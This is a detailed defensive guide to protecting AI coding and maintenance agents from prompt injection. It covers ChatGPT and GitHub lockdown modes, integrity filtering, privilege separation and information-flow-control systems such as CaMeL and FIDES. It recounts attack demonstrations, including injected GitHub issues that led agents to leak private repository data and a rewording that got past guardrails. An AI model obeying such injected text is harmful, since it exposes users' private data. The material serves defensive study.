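Stripping out a page's HTML, the code that defines a web page, can make injections more likely to succeed, because hidden text then looks like any other sentence. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on the original HTML. Part of that difference comes from errors, which occurred in 20.3% of the HTML runs, mostly because the pages were too long for some models.

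### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, uses stored web pages and removes whole features. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and in June began extending it to personal accounts.

The main purpose of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is to stop data from leaving. Suppose a prompt injection causes ChatGPT to open a web address that contains a password from the conversation. The attacker's server receives the password as part of the address, even if the page is blank. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies held on OpenAI's own network, so the request never reaches the attacker.

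OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the other restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't retrieve them from the web and may not display them in regular replies; users can still upload them |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it access to the network |
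| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis; users can still upload them |

These restrictions are fixed rules, so an attacker can't persuade the model to ignore them. But OpenAI states that an injection could still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file and affect ChatGPT's behavior or the accuracy of its answers. Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged. It blocks some inputs, such as live pages and downloaded files, but it mainly closes the routes by which data could get out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes it in much the same way, and adds that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

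Data can still leak through connected apps. In organisation-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off every app, and administrators decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable any action in an app they don't trust. Even in a trusted app, it advises against enabling actions that change something unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. By this standard, posting a comment in a public repository is high-risk.

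Lockdown Mode would not help the maintainers if they had built their agent on Codex, because it does not affect Codex's network access. They could write similar rules themselves, including one that stops the agent from posting public comments. Those rules would help keep a private file from leaking, but an injection in a bug report could still corrupt the code the agent proposes.

### Narrowing by form

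Sometimes an agent needs only a few facts from a stranger's text, such as which file a bug is in. A rule-based program usually can't find such facts in ordinary prose, so a model has to read it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two agents so that the one that acts never sees the prose.

A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and fills in a form, which the paper calls a handoff. Each field accepts only a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list the designer wrote in advance. Software enforces these types and gives the completed form to a privileged agent, which chooses the actions. The designer also limits the length of any list in the form, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. An injection that takes over the quarantined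 agent can pass on only a wrong number or a wrong choice.

Earlier designs, such as Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, hid everything that came from the untrusted text from the privileged agent. They stored it in opaque variables, which software can move around and the user can read, but the privileged agent cannot. That is enough for summarizing an email, since only the user has to read the summary, but not for an agent that has to decide what to do next based on the email.

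Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the separation:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent turns an email thread into a list of meeting times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.
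- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and selects a type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the suspicious lines of code. It identifies each file by its number in a list that software made beforehand. A planner that hasn't seen the report writes three plans for the fix. A judge that has seen it picks one, but returns only the plan's number.

| Agent | Model | Utility without separation | Utility with separation | Attack success rate without separation | Attack success rate with separation |
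|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling result is encouraging because a meeting time fits in a form without losing anything important. The shopping result is weaker evidence that separation does not hurt performance, since the unprotected agent also failed nearly four tasks in five. Bug fixing is the closest of the three to the maintenance agent's work, and there the protected agent fixed a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of details that people explain in ordinary language in a bug report. They had also removed feature requests from the test set. The protected agent would probably do worse on those, because a request for something new often has no faulty lines to point to.

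The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The test attacks were instructions to abandon a product, reveal a calendar or create a file, and none of those instructions fits in the forms. An attacker can still supply false values, which Jacob and colleagues don't count as prompt injection. Several fake reviews could raise a product's median score, and a misleading bug report could send the agent to the wrong file.

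The guarantee also covers only the text that the designer routes through the quarantined agent. In the shopping design, the privileged agent reads the rest of the product page directly, even though outside sellers write the product descriptions on many marketplaces. The bug-fixing agent reads the repository's code directly, and that code may include comments from strangers. In the scheduling design, software copies the meeting details from an opaque variable into the user's calendar. If the privileged agent reads that entry during a later run, it will see the text that the separation kept from it the first time.

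Some tasks can't be done this way. An agent can't answer a stranger's question without reading it, or follow the steps to reproduce a crash if it is given only the crash type. Even where a form would work, someone has to design it, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on the one for bug fixing.

In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI similarly recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text, such as choices from a list or validated JSON. It says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. JSON needs particular care because a field can have the right name and format and still contain a paragraph of free text. Jacob and colleagues' stricter rule would reject such a field.

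### Four rows of the maintainers' inventory

Applied to the maintenance agent, the steps might lead to these decisions:

| Input | Does the agent need it? | Narrower version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's display name | No | None needed | Block |
| Text of a linked web page | Only for some questions about other software | Stored copies of documentation that a maintainer has read | Admit those copies and block all other pages |
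| Test output | Yes, to check a proposed fix | The number of each failed test, and the line where it failed | Admit the numbers and block the text |
| Title and text of an issue | Yes | A form, for some bug fixes | Admit and guard against it |

The deployer can easily do without the display name because the account number and role already identify the author. If a reply should address the author by name, software can insert the name after the agent writes the reply.

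The software has to check both the address linked in the issue and the one it finally reaches, since a permitted page may redirect to another site. When a link leads to a page outside the list, the software can leave the link for a maintainer to open.

Reducing test output to numbers removes error messages, which often show what went wrong. The maintainers can measure the effect of removing them by rerunning old fixes with and without the messages. The numbers aren't fully trustworthy either, because if the test runs a stranger's code, that code may be able to make a failing test appear to pass, though it can't pass text to the agent.

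The issue text is the hardest input to narrow. Strangers report many of the bugs, so accepting issues only from known authors would defeat much of the agent's purpose. Storing a copy helps a little, because it prevents the author from changing the text during a run. A form would work for some bug fixes but leave other bugs unfixed, and it would not work for questions or feature requests. The maintainers could therefore give the full text to runs that only draft replies and a completed form to runs that change code.

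## Sorting by author and endorsement in GitHub's agent workflows

The maintainers have to let the agent read issue text, but it doesn't have to read every issue on every run. GitHub, which hosts their repository in this example, offers filters that sort issues and comments by author and, in the newer version, by whether a maintainer has endorsed them.

### The 2025 demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account that owned one public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop through the GitHub MCP server, which lets an agent read and change things on GitHub. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, then, acting as the account's owner, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories, and published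 it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching. The tools worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. It recommended rules around the agent, such as one that limits it to a single repository per session. That rule would have prevented this leak, although the planted text would still have reached the model.

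Someone also proposed an optional server filter that would show an agent only content from people with push access, the right to change a repository's code directly. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would probably remove many useful contributions.

### Lockdown mode

GitHub introduced such a filter, called lockdown mode, in December 2025. It is unrelated to the ChatGPT setting of the same name. According to GitHub's announcement, an agent that requests an issue or pull request gets an error if the author lacks push access. When the agent requests the comments under an issue, the server returns only those by authors with push access. Private repositories are exempt, and the operator has to switch the mode on.

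The same release added a sanitiser, on by default, that removes invisible characters and text that GitHub's pages do not display, regardless of who wrote them. A maintainer who checks an issue is now more likely to see the same text that the model receives, but a stranger can still put an injection in visible text.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a small test from August 2026. With lockdown on, the server refused to return a stranger's issue, as intended, but it also refused to return one whose author presumably had push access. The error message showed that the tester's access token could not look up the author's permissions, because the tester was not a collaborator on that repository. Withholding text when a check fails is the safe choice, but it makes lockdown mode a poor fit for an agent that reads other projects' issues, as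 the maintenance agent might when a bug comes from a library.

The bigger difficulty is that the maintainers of a public project want to hear from strangers. GitHub's documentation for agent workflows lists issue triage (sorting new issues), planning and spam detection among the jobs for which a deployer can turn lockdown off. Lockdown mode would therefore not protect the maintenance agent during much of its work.

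### Published flaws in lockdown mode

A fixed rule protects an agent only if the software applies it correctly, and researchers have published two flaws in the code behind lockdown mode. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes one that affected servers shared by several users. To decide whether an author was trustworthy, the server looked up repository permissions and kept the answers in a cache. It created the cache with the credentials of the first user who connected, and went on using those credentials for everyone else. This had three effects:

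- The server lets users read their own posts, but it compared each author's name with the first user's name, whoever was asking. The first user's posts could therefore pass as the reader's own.
- The server judged whether a repository was private, and who could push to it, from what the first user was able to see. A wrong answer could let a stranger's text through.
- If the first user's credentials expired, every later check failed until someone restarted the server.

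Docker Scout describes the third effect as breaking lockdown protection for all users. But in Classmethod's test, the server withheld the issue when a check failed, so expired credentials may have reduced users' access more than their safety. The flaw affected versions from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026).

The security firm Aikido reports a separate flaw, in which lockdown mode could incorrectly determine whether an author had push access or a repository was private. GitHub fixed it in version 1.0.3. Aikido lists every version back to 0.0.1 as affected. That range must be too broad, because version 0.4.0 was current when DevClass reported that the filter was still a proposal. A deployer that relies on lockdown mode should run at least version 1.1.2 and test the mode with accounts that have different permissions.

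### Integrity levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, lets maintainers describe a job in a text file and have an agent carry it out on GitHub's automation service. It filters what the agent reads by integrity level, a ranking of how far each item is trusted. A gateway between the agent and the GitHub MCP server works out the level of every issue, comment or pull request that a tool returns. It removes the items below a threshold that the maintainers set, and records each removal in a log. GitHub defines the levels in its reference manual, from highest to lowest:

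| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has merged into the code, and commits (saved changes) on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests made within the repository, not from someone's copy of it; everything in private repositories; certain bots |
| Unapproved | Items by people who have contributed before, and by first-time contributors |
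| None | Everything else, including items by users with no tie to the project |
| Blocked | Items by accounts on the project's block list |

The agent never sees blocked items. Maintainers can set any other level as the threshold, and the agent then sees items at that level or above. At "approved", for example, it sees approved and merged items.

The gateway takes the author's relationship to the project from GitHub's records, so a stranger who imitates a maintainer's comment, as in Choi and colleagues' attack, does not raise the comment's level. The gateway also labels each comment separately, so a maintainer's reply can reach the agent even if a stranger's report above it does not.

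In a large organisation, many members may lack push access to a particular repository, yet what they write there still counts as "approved".

If the maintainers of a public repository set no threshold, GitHub applies "approved". For private and internal repositories it applies no filter by default.

### Raising or lowering a single item

Maintainers can also change the level of particular authors or items. The gateway starts from the level in the table, called the base level, and applies the first of these rules that fits:

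1. If the author is on the block list, the level is "blocked".
2. If the item carries a refusal label, the level is "none".
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, the level is max(base, approved), meaning whichever of the two is higher.
4. If the item carries an approval label, the level is also max(base, approved).
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its base level.

An optional feature also lets maintainers change an item's level with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises the item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". GitHub describes reactions in the manual but leaves them out of its ordered list.

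*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gives a different order. The level starts from the author's relationship to the project. Trusted accounts, approval labels and endorsing reactions then apply in that order, and each can only raise the level. A disapproving reaction comes next and overrides any promotion, and the block list comes last and overrides everything.

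The post does not mention refusal labels, which are probably a later addition, since GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from April 2026, does not list them either. Most items end up at the same level under both descriptions, but reactions can produce different results:

- **An approval label and a maintainer's thumbs-down.** GitHub Next's order gives "none". The manual's list gives "approved", because it has no rule for reactions.
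- **A refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up.** Neither description settles this case.
- **A thumbs-down on a stranger's comment, after the maintainers have changed the level for disapproved items to "unapproved".** GitHub Next describes this level as a cap, which would leave the comment at "none". According to the manual, the reaction sets the item to this level, which would raise the comment to "unapproved".

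Maintainers who want to use reactions should try these cases on test issues first. Until then, they can hide an item more predictably with a refusal label.

### Five items at four thresholds

Suppose the maintainers use an approval label, a refusal label and a block list, but no reactions. Their public repository contains these five items:

| Item | Base level | Rule that applies | Final level | Thresholds at which the agent sees it |
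|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's pull request that a maintainer has merged | Merged | None | Merged | All four |
| A stranger's crash report with the approval label | None | Approval label | Approved | Approved, unapproved, none |
| A past contributor's comment | Unapproved | None | Unapproved | Unapproved, none |
| A maintainer's issue about a security hole, with the refusal label | Approved | Refusal label | None | None |
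| A comment from a collaborator's stolen account, now on the block list | Approved | Block list | Blocked | Never |

At the default threshold, the agent would see the merged pull request and the crash report. Without the approval label, the crash report would stay at "none", and the agent would see it only at the lowest threshold.

A stranger wrote both items that pass at the default threshold. They pass because a maintainer endorsed them, so their level is only as reliable as the maintainer's check.

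An endorsement can also become outdated. The crash report's author can edit it after a maintainer adds the label, and GitHub's manual doesn't describe any rule that withdraws the approval when the text changes. The maintainers could write a small program that removes the label after every edit.

### The guard and the reference monitor

The gateway uses a guard to assign labels to the data and a reference monitor to compare those labels with the agent's threshold. The guard for GitHub contains the rules about authors, merges and labels. It can also make read-only requests to GitHub, such as to find out who wrote an issue. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, guards only assign labels and never decide whether to grant access.

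The labels are sets of tags. In a simplified version, each level has all the tags of the levels below it and one more:

- blocked = { }
- none = {n}
- unapproved = {n, u}
- approved = {n, u, a}
- merged = {n, u, a, m}

If M is the set of tags that the threshold requires and L is the set on an item, the monitor admits the item only when

M ⊆ L

that is, when the item has every required tag. At the "approved" threshold, M is {n, u, a}. The past contributor's comment has only {n, u}, so the monitor removes it. A blocked item has no tags, so it fails even at the "none" threshold, which requires n.

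The monitor applies this comparison without any information about what the tags mean. GitHub Next takes this design from research on information flow control, and uses it so that developers can add a source, such as the task tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. The monitor is also small enough to check thoroughly. But it cannot detect a wrong label, so if the guard marks a stranger's comment as approved, the monitor will let it through.

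A guard can label each item in a response or give the whole response one label, but a single label doesn't distinguish between authors. According to the documentation, the default guard, which adds no tags, allows all operations, but missing tags can cause refusals once another guard has set requirements. Sources without their own guard therefore need testing.

### Choosing a threshold for each task

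GitHub and GitHub Next recommend thresholds for common tasks, and each choice keeps something from the agent:

| Task | Recommended threshold | What the agent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code review and code changes | Merged or approved | At "merged", every open pull request; at "approved", outsiders' pull requests that no maintainer has endorsed |
| Documentation | Approved | Outsiders' corrections that no maintainer has endorsed |
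| Triage | Unapproved | Reports from people with no tie to the project |
| Spam detection | None | Only items from blocked accounts |

GitHub Next recommends the "merged" threshold for code review, which suits an agent that looks for problems in existing code. An agent that reviews new changes can't use that threshold, because it has to read a pull request before anyone merges it.

The recommended triage setting also lets in less than its description suggests. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, presents a ready-made triage workflow called Repo Assist. The guide claims that Repo Assist sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users, but sets its threshold to "unapproved", which removes items from people with no tie to the project. GitHub's records gave the stranger's issue in Classmethod's test this status, and many first bug reports would get it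 too.

The maintenance agent's triage runs would therefore need the "none" threshold, at which the filter removes almost nothing. GitHub advises maintainers who choose this threshold to review a workflow's output before anyone applies it. The workflow must also declare each kind of change it may make, and GitHub blocks all others. This fits the principle in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) that software should stage and vet all writes.

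The maintainers could set up two workflows. A triage workflow, set to "none", would read every report but only suggest labels or draft replies. A separate workflow would propose code changes. It would be set to "approved", so it would receive a stranger's report only after a maintainer had read it and added the approval label.

The triage workflow must not be able to add that label. If it could, a stranger might persuade the triage agent to approve an issue, and the filter would then pass the issue to the agent that changes code. GitHub Next's example configuration uses "triaged" as the approval label, which a triage agent could easily have permission to apply. The maintainers should choose a label that only people can add.

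Maintainers who are unsure where to set a threshold can start at "approved" and read the log of removed items. If the log shows that a workflow keeps missing reports it needs, they can lower the threshold for that workflow alone.

### Text that passes the filter

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter depends on maintainers' accounts. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything they post from it counts as approved until someone adds the account to the block list. The attacker could also approve other people's issues. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's crash log into a comment, the log counts as approved too.

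In private repositories, every item counts as approved unless it carries a refusal label or comes from a blocked account, so the filter's "approved", "unapproved" and "none" thresholds mostly give the same result. But a private repository can still contain outsiders' text, such as customer emails that support staff have pasted into issues. A deployer with such a repository can set the threshold to "merged", put refusal labels on issues containing pasted emails, or treat all of its issues as untrusted.

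Before the agent starts, a workflow can run ordinary commands, for example to save a list of open issues in a file for the agent. A separate proxy filters what those commands fetch from GitHub, but it applies only the threshold and the list of permitted repositories. It ignores the block list, trusted users, approval labels and refusal labels.

With the five items above and a threshold of "approved", the agent's own tools would return the merged pull request and the approved crash report. A command run in a preparatory step would return the merged pull request, the issue about the security hole and the comment from the stolen account. It would leave out the crash report because it doesn't check the approval label. The maintainers can avoid this mismatch by having the agent fetch issues through its own tools, or by checking the lists again in the preparatory step.

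### GitLost and the limits of filtering by author

In July 2026, the security firm Noma published a demonstration of an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that resembled the one from 2025. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow, which started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

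The researchers opened an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had added guardrails against this, but a small change in the issue's wording got past them.

Neither InfoQ nor The Next Web reports the workflow's integrity threshold. The default for public repositories should have removed a stranger's issue, so the workflow may have used a lower threshold. The issue's text may also have reached the model without passing through the gateway, which checks only what tools return. Without knowing the threshold, readers can't tell from the demonstration whether integrity filtering failed or wasn't in use.

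It does show what can happen when a workflow that reads strangers' issues can also read private files. A triage workflow set to "none" reads strangers' issues by design. GitHub Next says integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks private data but doesn't yet control where it goes.

The maintainers can use the setting for permitted repositories to limit the workflow to their public repository. By default, the setting includes every repository that the workflow's access token can reach. They should also give the workflow a token that works only for the public repository, so that a mistake in the filter's settings would not expose the private repositories.

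## Tracking what an untrusted input has touched

Once the maintenance agent has read a stranger's bug report, the maintainers need to know which of the agent's later actions the report could have influenced. Software can track this by giving each piece of data an integrity label and passing that label on to whatever the agent produces from the data. This technique, which security researchers call information flow control, dates from the 1970s. It is harder to apply to language models because nobody can see which parts of its context a model used.

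### How labels combine

Chinaei's rule for combined data also works with just two labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the model produces z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two labels. So T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. If the agent summarises a thread that contains one stranger's comment, the summary is untrusted, even if every sentence in it happens to come from a maintainer. (GitHub's integrity levels rank single items in a similar way, with five values where this scheme has two.)

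The context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. A tool call takes the label of the context in which the model chose it, and each of the call's arguments has its own label.

Under the trusted-action policy, the software allows a consequential call, meaning one that changes something or could do harm, only if the model decided to make it in a trusted context. Any argument that has to be trusted, such as the recipient of a payment, must also have the label T. Calls that only read something are always allowed.

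If the labels are correct, an injection in a bug report can't cause a consequential call by itself, even if the software doesn't recognise it, because any context that contains the injection has the label U. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### Six steps of a run

Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to fix the crash described in the newest issue and then to close issue 12, which she has already resolved. The software labels the code on the main branch as trusted.

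| Step | What the agent does | Label of the new text | Label of the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the request | T | T | |
| 2 | Reads the contribution rules | T | T | Allowed |
| 3 | Reads the newest issue, which a stranger wrote | U | U | Allowed |
| 4 | Reads the installer's code | T | U | Allowed |
| 5 | Tries to propose a fix | | U | Refused |
| 6 | Tries to close issue 12 | | U | Refused |

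The context becomes untrusted at step 3 and stays untrusted after the agent reads trusted code at step 4, because U ⊔ T = U. The refusal at step 5 is reasonable because the stranger's report shaped the fix, but the refusal at step 6 is not, since the maintainer asked for issue 12 to be closed before the agent had read anything from a stranger. A single label for the whole context doesn't record why the agent chose an action.

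The agent could have closed issue 12 before step 3. Doing the trusted work first has no drawback, but it doesn't help with the fix. The software could also ask a maintainer to approve each refused call, but she would then have to approve every consequential call after step 3.

Kolluri and colleagues add a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read a piece of data. Only people on both lists may read data that combines two sources:

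{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For tools that send data out, they allow a call if every recipient has permission to read the data, even when the context is untrusted. Under this rule, the agent could still post a public comment after step 3 as long as it had drawn only on public text. The rule would keep a private file from leaking, but it wouldn't stop a stranger from getting the agent to post something false or abusive, so the maintainers may prefer to treat comments as consequential.

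### Hiding the text from the model that acts

The context stays trusted if the model that chooses the actions never sees the stranger's text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided the work between a privileged and a quarantined model, as Jacob and colleagues later did. The quarantined model has no tools, and ordinary software, which he called the controller, passes data between the two. If a maintainer asks for a summary of the newest issue, the run goes like this:

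1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the issue.
2. The controller stores the text in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable.
4. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a second variable.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show the second variable to the maintainer.

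Willison let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when software can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories. He called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets unverified text through removes the protection. The quarantined model's summary could also trick the person who reads it.

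The pattern also doesn't catch false data. If the quarantined model takes an email address from an issue, the stranger who wrote the issue decides where the agent's email goes.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also checks where such values come from. A model turns the user's request into a short program before anything from outside arrives. If a maintainer wants a summary of the newest issue in the team's chat, the program might be:

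```
issue   = fetch_newest_issue()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", issue)
post(channel = "maintainers", text = summary)
```

Software runs the program, labels each value by its origin, and checks the labels before each tool call. Here the channel comes from the maintainer's request, and a policy can allow untrusted text in a chat message. A stranger can influence the summary but can't change the channel or add a line to the program.

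Li and colleagues report that CaMeL brings the attack success rate on AgentDojo close to zero and keeps utility high. But Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

### Letting the agent choose what to read

CaMeL's program can't change in response to what the tools return. It can post a summary of an issue without knowing what the issue says, but it can't fix a bug that way, because the report determines which file needs changing. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an exact definition of the difference. Let D be the set of all data the agent might encounter, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is d. The task is data independent if

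⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turns out to be. Posting the summary is data independent, and fixing the bug is data dependent.

Their system, FIDES, attempts both kinds of task:

1. When a tool returns data, the software checks whether adding it would make the context less trusted. If it wouldn't, the model sees the data directly. If it would, the software stores the data in a variable.
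2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. If the model needs a particular fact, it can put a question to a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. The label records the format, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.
4. If that isn't enough, the model can open the variable. The text then enters the context, which becomes untrusted.
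5. Before each consequential call, the software checks the labels against the policy.

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection when Costa and colleagues enforced suitable policies. When they switched the policy checks off, some attacks still worked, so hiding text in variables is not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer, probably because variables complicate the model's work.

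For the crash in the maintainers' newest issue, FIDES might find the right file through step 3. But if the agent then has to read the whole report to understand the bug, it meets the same refusal as in the six-step run.

### Planning with the labels in view

The model in FIDES isn't given the policies the software enforces, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose the ability to act. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

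The model can also ask the user to endorse a text, that is, to read it and mark it as trusted. If k consequential calls follow, approving them one by one interrupts the user k times, while endorsing the text interrupts the user once. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items. But if the agent only needs the text to write an answer, k is zero and an endorsement wastes the user's time, so Prudentia leaves the choice to the model. In the six-step run, if a maintainer endorsed the issue at step 3, the context would stay trusted, and the agent could then propose the fix and close issue 12.

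Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. The approval count leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing the tasks that need the most approvals.

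No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person always rejects a harmful call when asked. In practice, people get tired of approving calls. An attacker can't prevent the software from asking, but may be able to influence what the person sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia stopped every attack without needing any approvals. Injections diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the site and model. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote.

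### Data that nobody has labelled

A deployer who adds a new tool may not know how to label its results. Calling them all untrusted stops the agent from acting, and calling them trusted is dangerous. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, introduce an "unknown" label that postpones the decision. It doesn't rank between trusted and untrusted. The software keeps the label L that it has established so far, together with a set S of sources that nobody has classified. When it combines two pieces of data, it combines both parts:

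(L₁ ⊔ L₂, S₁ ∪ S₂)

The agent can go on reading and summarising. When it attempts a call that requires trusted data, the software must classify each source in S using a cast, a function the deployer registered in advance. For posts from the project's forum, a cast might look up the author's account number and return T if the account belongs to a maintainer. Each cast has a ceiling, so the maintainers could stop the cast for web pages from ever returning T. If no cast applies, the software blocks the call. The system is only as safe as its casts, because one that wrongly returns T would let a stranger's text through.

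APPA also lets the agent read untrusted text in a temporary copy of its conversation. The copy becomes untrusted, but it can return only values from a fixed set, and the original stays as it was. A false value can still get through, as with Jacob and colleagues' forms, but APPA's agent creates the copy only when it needs one.

They also prove that once the software refuses a call because the context isn't trusted enough, the agent can't reverse the refusal by reading more data, since new data never makes a context more trusted. APPA therefore tells the agent which remedies remain, such as having a person or a registered program approve that exact call.

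In tests on a public benchmark and on simulated office work, agents protected by APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The result depends on the policies Kravchenko and colleagues used.

### Rules for individual fields

A stranger's influence on the text of a comment is often harmless, but influence on where the agent posts it may not be. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, therefore set rules for each field of a tool call. Their system, IntentCap, distinguishes four sources:

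| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure |
| Tool definitions | How to call the tool, and with which credentials |
| Tool results and files | Observed values, such as the figures in a table |

In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. A model proposes the tool call, but a fixed program checks that the repository's name was copied from the user's request, so it rejects any call that names the attacker's repository. The PDFs can still contribute to the body of the issue.

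Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the IntentCap checker wrongly accepted none. When they merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. When they merged only two sources, it accepted 43% to 50%. They have not yet tested the checker against attackers who adapt to it.

Field rules would help when the maintenance agent posts comments, because the software could require the issue number to come from the maintainer. They would help much less with code changes, because the dangerous part is the code, which the agent has to write using the bug report.

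### Learning what normal runs look like

Someone has to write the policies for all of these systems. Sequeira and Iqbal instead have Agent-Sentry learn from earlier runs what the agent normally does. It records each run as a provenance graph, in which every tool call is a point and arrows show where the call's arguments came from. It then checks each new action in up to three stages:

1. **Structure.** A classifier compares the sources of the arguments and the order of the calls with those in earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it, or passes it on as ambiguous. It doesn't judge what any outside text means, so rewording an injection has little effect on it.
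2. **Allowlist.** If the action is ambiguous, the software looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers. It allows those that it has seen in harmless runs and that come from a trusted source.
3. **Model judge.** A language model compares whatever remains with the user's request. It sees short excerpts of the untrusted text.

If the maintenance agent had only ever commented on the issue it was asked about, it would look unusual for the agent to comment on a different issue whose number came from a stranger's text.

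Sequeira and Iqbal's headline result is that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of benign runs. They obtained these figures by fitting the rules and testing them on the same runs. When they held some runs back for testing, the results were lower:

| Defence, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | Successful injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on the runs used to fit it | 94.3% | 95.1% |
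| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on other runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, tested on other runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

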